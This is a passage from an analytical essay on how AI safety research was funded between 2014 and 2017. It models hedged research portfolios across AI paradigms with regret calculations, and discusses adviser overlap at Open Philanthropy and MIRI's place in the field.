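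Larks thought MIRI's turn towards machine learning was possibly a mistake, because the work seemed to be outside MIRI's expertise and mainstream researchers were much more able to do it than to do formal agent theory. Larks was asking what the work would add to the field. Open Philanthropy had similar doubts about MIRI's expertise, but it was asking whether MIRI's own research would improve, and it hoped the new research might turn out better than the old.

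By December 2017 Larks was relieved that MIRI had changed direction less than expected, but MIRI had published nothing as important as logical induction that year. Much of its new work was in online posts that outsiders found hard to assess. CHAI was not looking for more money, and FHI had asked Larks not to review it. Larks gave mainly to MIRI and GCRI, which had spent only about $117,000 that year.

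In the review for 2018, after the cut-off, Larks considered MIRI's decision to keep most of its results private. Larks saw good reasons for secrecy, but also thought donors could not simply trust an organisation that said its secret work was valuable. Larks also contrasted making current machine learning safer with reasoning directly about superintelligent systems, and after three years of reading the field's papers was still not sure how to value one against the other.

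Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had won an FLI award to study how to divide safety funding, considered the whole field when making a personal donation. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) wrote that his opinion of MIRI's approach had hardly changed, but the distribution of other work had. Other technical safety research was mostly short of people, while MIRI had been finding new researchers and had just missed a fundraising target. He guessed that, relative to other technical safety work, MIRI was 5 to 20 times more attractive as a use of money than as a use of labour. No single research agenda convinced him, so he wanted the field to pursue a portfolio of them.

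### What money could not buy

Money was not the main limit for much of the field. Bengio had received all the money he could use for safety research, and laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind already had large budgets. New centers also found it hard to hire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had existed in some form since at least March 2014, but Larks found no published research on its website in December 2016 and attributed this partly to trouble with hiring.

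Supervisors were scarce too. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought graduate students would be substantially more productive with a supervisor. But a supervisor needed to understand both the technical subject and what might go wrong with far more advanced systems, and few senior academics had spent much time on the second question. Funders could pay for more students, but larger grants would not give professors more time to supervise them.

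The formula can include these limits by adding a maximum cᵢ for each line:

xᵢ ≤ cᵢ

Suppose a funder has $4 million a year, returns are logarithmic, and three paradigms with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 each have one specialist line of research. If each line can use any amount, the best split is $2 million, $1.2 million and $0.8 million. If the line for the most likely paradigm can use only $400,000, the funder should split the remaining $3.6 million between the other two lines in a 3 to 2 ratio, giving them $2.16 million and $1.44 million. The least likely paradigm then gets more than three times as much as the most likely, so someone who saw only the grants might badly misjudge what the funder believed.

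MIRI was the main exception to the shortage of opportunities. Soares said in 2016 that it could use $3 million to $4 million a year, about twice its budget, to employ nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. Donors who wanted to pay for more research immediately therefore had a reason to fund MIRI's work on formal agent theory, even if they had little confidence in it. For some neglected kinds of AI, such as brain-inspired AI, a funder would first have had to find somebody willing to start a research programme.

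Funders could also save their money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations from people interested in the distant future, had made only one fairly small grant related to AI safety by December 2017 and still held about 96 per cent of its money. Saving let the fund decide later what to support, but the money would be useful then only if somebody was meanwhile training people it could fund.

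### Advisers who were also researchers

The same few people influenced many of these decisions. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, and all four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano had also won an FLI award, and the FLI programme had supported a workshop that Steinhardt ran. By the time of the OpenAI grant, Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections when it announced the grant.

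Four people who share assumptions provide less information than four who do not. If n equally accurate judges make errors with correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With four advisers and a correlation of 0.6, this is about 1.4. A fifth adviser from the same circle would raise it only to about 1.5, while an equally accurate adviser with unrelated errors would raise it to about 2.4. Nobody measured the real correlation, so these numbers only illustrate how much an outside opinion could be worth.

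Open Philanthropy and its advisers may have been biased in the same way, because they shared the intuition that safety research works best when it is closely connected to the latest machine learning. This intuition counted against MIRI and in favour of OpenAI, so if it was wrong, it could have distorted several grants in the same direction. Karnofsky acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber", but he mainly worried that its advisers and the effective altruism community had made AI risk seem too important.

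Another, more innocent explanation for the overlap is that few people could do the job. A good judge of MIRI's work needed to understand the mathematics, modern machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy spoke to 25 AI researchers outside its usual circle and looked for sceptics. Most of the researchers had not spent much time thinking about the risks. They could give a general reaction to Open Philanthropy's plans, but few could have compared two detailed research agendas.

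Some of the connections could also have favored MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, and Dewey had been a research associate there. Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff partly to avoid a conflict of interest over Christiano's earlier work. It thought Christiano's relative optimism about MIRI might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, though loyalty to former colleagues could also have explained it.

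Both explanations can be true, because a field with few competent judges will tend to rely on people who know each other. The enthusiastic 2017 review of logical induction helped because the reviewer did not share the advisers' general scepticism. Even so, Open Philanthropy gave the review extra weight partly because at least one of its close advisers rated the reviewer as outstanding.

Donors who wanted a second opinion had few options. Nick Beckstead led the investigation for Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI, and by 2017 he also managed the Long-Term Future Fund, so donors who gave to the fund to diversify away from Open Philanthropy were still relying largely on his judgement. Larks admired Beckstead and thought he was probably the most important funder of AI safety work, but did not want the field to depend on one person.

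## A hedged portfolio built from what was known in 2017

To use the formula for dividing a budget, a funder needs the chance of each paradigm and the transfer rate of each line of research. By the end of 2017, a funder could make reasonable guesses about the chances but had hardly any evidence about transfer. A funder could still use rough numbers to find out which guesses change how the budget is divided, and how much worse the result would be if a guess were wrong.

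### Numbers for the formula

For simplicity, this calculation divides the possible sources of general AI into three groups. "Deep learning" includes collections of services. "Explicit reasoners" are logic-based systems, probabilistic reasoners and cognitive architectures. "Something else" covers brain-inspired systems, brain emulation and anything nobody had described.

| | Deep learning | Explicit reasoners | Something else |
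|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate of formal agent theory | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Transfer rate of assistance games | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Transfer rate of deep reinforcement-learning safety | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Transfer rate of robustness | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance, end of 2014 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance, end of 2017 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The transfer rates are illustrative judgements that nobody at the time had measured or proposed. Formal agent theory gets 0.1 for deep learning because Open Philanthropy's advisers thought it especially unlikely to help there. Deep reinforcement-learning safety gets 0.8 instead of 1 because developers might not train general AI mainly by reward.

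The chances are also simplified. The earlier central estimates add up to 30, 20 and 50 per cent for 2014, and 55, 10 and 35 per cent for 2017. Explicit reasoners have a larger share in the simplified figures because a design nobody had described might still contain an explicit planner, as AlphaGo did.

Returns are logarithmic. If U is a portfolio's expected benefit and U* is the best possible, the portfolio's regret, as a share of the budget, is

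1 − exp(U − U*)

A regret of 10 per cent means that the best portfolio could have done equally well with a tenth less money.

### The best split in 2014

With the 2014 chances, the best portfolio contains only formal agent theory and deep reinforcement-learning safety. If a share x goes to the second and the rest to theory, the expected benefit is

0.3 ln(0.1 + 0.7x) + 0.3 ln(0.8 − 0.5x) + 0.4 ln(0.4 − 0.3x)

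The slope is zero when x is about 0.33, so theory should get 67 per cent of the money and deep reinforcement-learning safety 33 per cent. The expected benefit is then −0.948.

In reality, MIRI accounted for almost all technical spending that year. An all-theory portfolio has an expected benefit of −1.124, so its regret is 1 − exp(−0.176), or 16 per cent. Nearly all the loss comes from the deep-learning case, where the field would have had 0.1 units of useful work instead of 0.33.

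The loss from putting all the money into theory is smaller than one might expect. Theory was the most useful line of research in scenarios with a combined probability of 70 per cent, and even the best portfolio would have given it two-thirds of the money.

### The best split in 2017

By the end of 2017, the chance that advanced AI would be based on deep learning had doubled. With that change, the best research portfolio is 19 per cent formal agent theory and 81 per cent deep reinforcement-learning safety.

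The best split gives no money to robustness or assistance games, but both come close to being funded. At that split, an extra dollar for either funded line adds 1 unit of benefit, compared with 0.99 for robustness and 0.97 for assistance games. Robustness would get money if its transfer rate to deep learning were 0.72 instead of 0.7, and assistance games would if theirs were 0.44 instead of 0.4, but nobody could have estimated the rates that precisely.

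Many different portfolios are almost equally good. For example, moving 20 per cent of the budget from deep reinforcement-learning safety to robustness is only as bad as losing 0.5 per cent of the budget. These results therefore can't justify closing a line of research.

The forecast mix for 2017 was 37 per cent formal agent theory, 11 per cent assistance games, 37 per cent deep reinforcement-learning safety and 15 per cent mixed academic work, which is counted here as robustness. Its regret is about 6 per cent. It had less work that would be useful for deep learning than the best portfolio had (0.48 units against 0.66), but more for explicit reasoners and for other kinds of AI.

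### If MIRI was right about transfer

MIRI would have rejected the transfer rate of 0.1. It argued in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that foundational research "will make it easier to develop aligned systems in the future", and expected this to hold for many designs. MIRI never gave a rate, but 0.5 for deep learning is a reasonable approximation of its view.

This one change reverses the answer for 2017, making the best portfolio about 80 per cent formal agent theory and 20 per cent deep reinforcement-learning safety. The best portfolio for 2014 becomes all theory, which is what the field had.

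The table gives each portfolio's regret under the 2017 chances. The transfer rate from theory to deep learning is 0.1 in the sceptical view and 0.5 in the favourable view.

| Portfolio (theory / assistance games / deep reinforcement learning / robustness) | Regret, sceptical view | Regret, favourable view |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 2017 mix (37 / 11 / 37 / 15) | 6% | 6% |
| Best on the sceptical view (19 / 0 / 81 / 0) | 0% | 9% |
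| Best on the favourable view (80 / 0 / 20 / 0) | 29% | 0% |
| Compromise (40 / 0 / 60 / 0) | 3% | 4% |
| Equal shares (25 / 25 / 25 / 25) | 5% | 10% |

A funder who followed MIRI's view and was wrong would lose about three times as much as one who followed the sceptics and was wrong. The first funder would put 80 per cent of the money into theory, which might leave very little useful work for the most likely paradigm. The second would put 81 per cent into deep reinforcement-learning safety, which would leave the less likely paradigms short of work, although theory would still cover part of the gap.

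The compromise has the smallest worst-case regret of any portfolio of these four lines. Minimising worst-case regret is reasonable when people can't agree on how likely MIRI is to be right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same measure to compare ways of dividing computing power when a developer must commit to one before knowing how productive safety research will be.

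A funder willing to estimate the probability that MIRI was right could do slightly better on average. At a probability of 25 per cent, theory should get 26 per cent of the budget, and at 50 per cent it should get 35 per cent. The forecast share of 37 per cent would therefore have suited a funder who thought MIRI was slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Equal shares do no better than the forecast mix overall, although they give the highest possible effective number of lines.

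### Why transfer matters more than the odds

On the sceptical view, theory should get 35 per cent of the 2017 budget if deep learning has a 50 per cent chance, 4 per cent if it has a 70 per cent chance, and nothing if it has more than about a 73 per cent chance. This assumes the remaining probability is divided equally. Although these are large changes in the split, a funder who put the chance at 50 or 70 per cent when it was really 60 per cent would lose only about 2 per cent.

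A funder's beliefs would have to be much more wrong to cause a serious loss. A funder who still held the 2014 beliefs at the end of 2017 would have put 67 per cent into theory and lost 18 per cent. But the results in Go and speech recognition were public by then, and a careful funder would have noticed them.

The transfer rate was far more uncertain. The best share of the budget for theory is 19 per cent at a rate of 0.1, 37 per cent at 0.3, 80 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at about 0.55. At low rates, theory is a hedge that helps mainly if deep learning fails to produce general AI. It becomes useful under any paradigm as the rate rises, and then competes with deep reinforcement-learning safety as the main line of research.

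People also had reasons unrelated to technical skill to disagree about the rate. A reader of Daniel Dewey's July 2017 post on MIRI argued that theory would be worth more if AI improved very suddenly, because developers would have only one chance and would need to get the fundamentals right. If AI improved gradually, they could test several methods and correct their mistakes.

To a funder who gave the two views about transfer equal chances, learning which was right before dividing the 2017 budget would have been worth about 3 per cent of it, or roughly $190,000 a year. Dewey suggested a test in a discussion of *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). AlphaGo has to judge positions without calculating every line of play, which is a form of logical uncertainty, so researchers could try to use MIRI's theory to predict how such a system might fail. One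 failed attempt would not have settled the matter, but a success would have been strong evidence for a higher rate of transfer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

With the earlier, unsimplified central estimates for 2017 (55, 10 and 35 per cent), the best portfolio on the sceptical view changes completely, to 13 per cent theory and 87 per cent robustness, because robustness has a slightly higher transfer rate to "something else" than deep reinforcement-learning safety does. The forecast mix still loses about 6 per cent on that view. On the favourable view, the best portfolio is almost all theory, and the forecast mix loses about 10 per cent. The size of the loss is therefore more reliable than the list of research lines that deserve funding.

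Another reader of Dewey's post warned that methods close to ordinary machine learning might all fail for the same reason, and that most researchers might miss it because they shared the same training. A single set of transfer rates leaves out this risk. Suppose there is a one in four chance that deep reinforcement-learning safety and robustness both have a transfer rate of only 0.2 to deep learning, while assistance games keep their rate of 0.4. The best portfolio on the sceptical view is then about 70 per cent assistance games and 30 per cent deep reinforcement-learning safety. Theory gets nothing, because it would help even less if those methods failed.

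Assistance games would probably have the same blind spot as the rest of machine learning. But the example is still a reason not to treat the zeros in the table as judgements on whole research programmes.

The case for a mixed portfolio in 2017 also depends on returns falling fairly quickly. If returns follow a square root instead of a logarithm, a sceptic in 2017 should put everything into deep reinforcement-learning safety, and the forecast mix loses 14 per cent. With constant returns, the loss is 22 per cent. Even on the favourable view, if returns are constant, everything should go into deep reinforcement-learning safety, because its average transfer rate is 0.56 and theory's is 0.54.

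Counting all the mixed academic work as robustness is generous, since only about two-fifths of its funding went to robustness projects. If the projects on human values count as assistance games and the few remaining ones as useless, the forecast mix's regret on the sceptical view rises from 6 to 10 per cent. Counting all the mixed work except the robustness projects as useless raises it to 15 per cent, but this is probably too harsh because it gives no credit for work such as explaining an AI system's decisions.

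#### Limits on hiring

On the sceptical view, the best portfolio would have required the field to spend more than twice as much on deep reinforcement-learning safety as forecast, and few people could have done that work. If its share were capped at the forecast 37 per cent, the best portfolio would be 8 per cent theory, 15 per cent assistance games, 37 per cent deep reinforcement-learning safety and 40 per cent robustness. This does only about 1 per cent worse than the uncapped portfolio, because robustness is a close substitute for deep reinforcement-learning safety.

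But robustness researchers willing to think about general AI were also scarce, and new centers hired slowly. If the three lines other than theory were already as large as they could be, the remaining money could only be given to MIRI or kept. The forecast mix would then have been the best way to spend the whole budget that year, even for a sceptic.

Companies paid for the deep reinforcement-learning safety teams, so other funders controlled only about $3.6 million of the $5.7 million forecast. To reach the compromise portfolio, those funders should have spent about $2.3 million on theory and the rest on safety work for deep learning. MIRI's forecast budget was $2.1 million, so on this calculation it was close to the right size. The larger question was how to spend the other $1.5 million.

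The total budget was not really fixed either. A reader of Dewey's post pointed out that Good Ventures had far more money than safety researchers could use, and thought it should pursue every decent opportunity. A donor in that position doesn't have to cut theory to pay for something else, and should compare each grant with the best use of the money outside AI safety. The percentages then matter mostly for allocating people and attention.

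#### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10 million a year, nearly twice what the whole field was forecast to spend on technical work in 2017. If all of it counts as deep reinforcement-learning safety, the large grants of 2016 and 2017 have a regret of about 1 per cent on the sceptical view and 13 per cent on the favourable view. If only a tenth went to safety, the regret is 6 per cent on the sceptical view and 11 per cent on the favourable view.

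A sceptic who counts the whole sum would therefore rate the grants as excellent, because they funded the most likely paradigm. But that rating means little if most of the money didn't pay for safety research.

### What a better-hedged portfolio would have added

At the best 2017 split on the sceptical view, a new line of research deserves money if

0.90 × t₁ + 0.50 × t₂ + 1.27 × t₃ > 1

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are its transfer rates to deep learning, explicit reasoners and something else. Help with "something else" counts most because that group had the least useful work for its probability.

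#### Learning from what people write and do

Dewey preferred training AI to reason from human examples and feedback over formal agent theory, but few people worked on this approach. One reader estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's approach, and worried that it looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Paul Christiano was apparently the only person both working on it and available to answer objections.

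Christiano replied that the approach was easier to criticise because he was already writing code for it. He also thought many of its problems would arise for MIRI too. For example, both machine learning and ideal theories of induction need a way to stop a system from learning something that works in training but fails disastrously later. He suggested concentrating on the difficulties the two approaches shared, which is good advice for a funder who can't tell which approach will succeed.

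A better-hedged portfolio would have funded a second group to work on training AI from human comparisons, and critics to examine the approach. Some of the work should have been on text. By mid-2017, people had trained simulated robots with little human effort by comparing video clips, and OpenAI had found that a text predictor could learn to recognize sentiment without labels. Even without foreseeing modern language models, a funder could have seen that combining these results deserved a small project.

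#### Systems made of separate parts

One neglected assumption on Viktoriya Krakovna's list was that general AI would be modular. If safety research on modular systems had transfer rates of 0.5 to deep learning, 0.7 to explicit reasoners and 0.3 to something else, it would score 1.18 on the test above and deserve funding. These rates are also guesses, but the work could plausibly have been useful in all three groups because developers can divide a system into parts whatever the parts are made of.

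Researchers could have studied how to limit each part's abilities and whether one part could reliably check another. They could also have tested overlapping safeguards. Krakovna's example was to tell a system directly to preserve breathable air while also teaching it a general concept of harm that includes air pollution. If the system learned the general concept badly, the direct instruction might still protect people.

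#### Looking inside networks

If interpretability's transfer rates are 0.8 to deep learning and 0.1 to everything else, it scores only 0.90 and fails the test by itself. But it could have made other research more useful. Christiano thought one plausible way to make MIRI's approach reliable was to look inside hypotheses that nobody had been able to read. Another was to work out which features of a hypothesis lead to disastrous failures and exclude hypotheses that have them. He expected either method would probably apply to machine-learning models too.

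If interpretability had raised theory's transfer rate to deep learning from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain would have been worth about 2 per cent of the 2017 budget, or $120,000 a year. Raising it to 0.3 would have been worth about $300,000. Google Brain's safety effort, which included Chris Olah's work on interpretability, cost an estimated $150,000. A second small team would have been a reasonable bet, though nobody knew whether methods developed for image classifiers would reveal a system's goals.

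#### Money for later

On the sceptical view, holding back a fifth of the budget until the paradigm was clear, and then spending it on the most suitable line of research, would have been worth as much as a 13 per cent larger budget. This assumes that the funder would recognise the paradigm in time and that researchers could use the money quickly. The reserve would not be worthwhile if the chance of it coming too late to help were more than about one in three.

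Open Philanthropy's donors already had a large reserve in practice, because they had given only a small part of their fortune to AI safety. The field still needed a few people working in each neglected area, with a promise of more money if their paradigm began to look likely.

Even so, not every gap justified its own programme. Brain-inspired AI had about a 10 per cent chance in the central estimates. If the forecast mix of research kept about a quarter of its value when applied to that kind of AI, an extra dollar for a specialist programme would have added less than half as much as the average dollar in the portfolio. If the mix kept only a twentieth of its value, the extra dollar would have added twice as much as the average one. A sensible first grant would have funded a cheap study of which fraction was closer to the truth.

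### The case that the field was too concentrated

In February 2017 *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* described the field of 2014 as "not very diverse", with a technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning. Deep learning's results in image recognition and Atari games were already public in 2014. The field would have needed to move about $310,000 to safety work on deep learning to reach the best split on the sceptical view, or raise enough new money to reach the same proportion. The mistake would have been cheap to avoid, since $310,000 was roughly the cost of one researcher at a company or five typical FLI projects.

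By 2017 the field had more lines of research, but its new money was again concentrated, this time mostly in machine learning. Much of that research was about agents trained by reward. Almost no safety work was specifically about language, modular systems or cognitive architectures. The evidence for deep learning justified a large shift toward it, but not such a narrow choice of problems within it.

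The choice of advisers may have made this worse. A reader of Dewey's post complained that Open Philanthropy had asked researchers with machine-learning views to assess MIRI, but had apparently not asked comparable critics to assess the OpenAI grant. The reader named several people outside MIRI who understood its theory and could have helped. Another reader, though critical of deep learning, thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. Outside advisers might not have changed the decision, but they could have shown whether it relied on a shared assumption.

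### The case that concentration was right

A field with less than $1 million a year for technical research may be too small to divide. Using the 2014 chances, theory's average transfer rate is 0.43, compared with 0.41 for assistance games, 0.37 for deep reinforcement-learning safety and 0.35 for robustness. If returns are constant, spending everything on theory was therefore the best choice, even for a sceptic. That assumption is reasonable for a few researchers, and splitting them might have left two teams too small to achieve much.

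MIRI's work was also hard to replace. In December 2017 Larks called its research "a long-shot bet" on MIRI's view of the future, but thought MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" given that view. Deep learning, by contrast, had rich companies and thousands of researchers who could take up safety later. Open Philanthropy also considered how different MIRI's research was from other safety work when it increased its support that year.

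Early funding for MIRI paid for more than theorems about ideal agents. Dewey noted that AI researchers were much more interested in some other problems MIRI had raised, such as how to give a machine the right values and how to make it accept correction. CHAI's researchers were publishing on both by 2017. If some of MIRI's budget helped start other lines of research, a transfer rate that counts only the theory understates what donors got for their money.

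These arguments are stronger for 2014 than for 2017. By 2017 the field could support several teams, so a second or third line of research no longer had to take resources from MIRI. The best argument for concentration in 2017 was for concentrating on deep learning, which had become by far the most likely paradigm. Someone who gave it a 75 per cent chance and shared the sceptics' doubts about theory should have put the whole budget into safety work for deep learning.

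### After 2017

Some developers now plan openly around one paradigm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that the current way of building leading AI systems will remain dominant for the foreseeable future, but acknowledges that the company may have to revise this assumption. It also discusses the objection that a new paradigm could replace the current one.

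Funders still pay for hedges too. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI wanted to support "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's main methods don't scale as expected. The fund has more than £27 million, well over twice what the field spent on technical research from 2014 to 2017. It supports research in subjects ranging from computational complexity to cognitive science.

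Researchers still dispute how well formal agent theory transfers to AI systems built from neural networks. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that events have vindicated Christiano's idea of prosaic AGI, because AI has come much closer to general ability without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. But the researcher is also excited about using agent foundations to align neural networks, a combination that Christiano's original argument for prosaic alignment left out.
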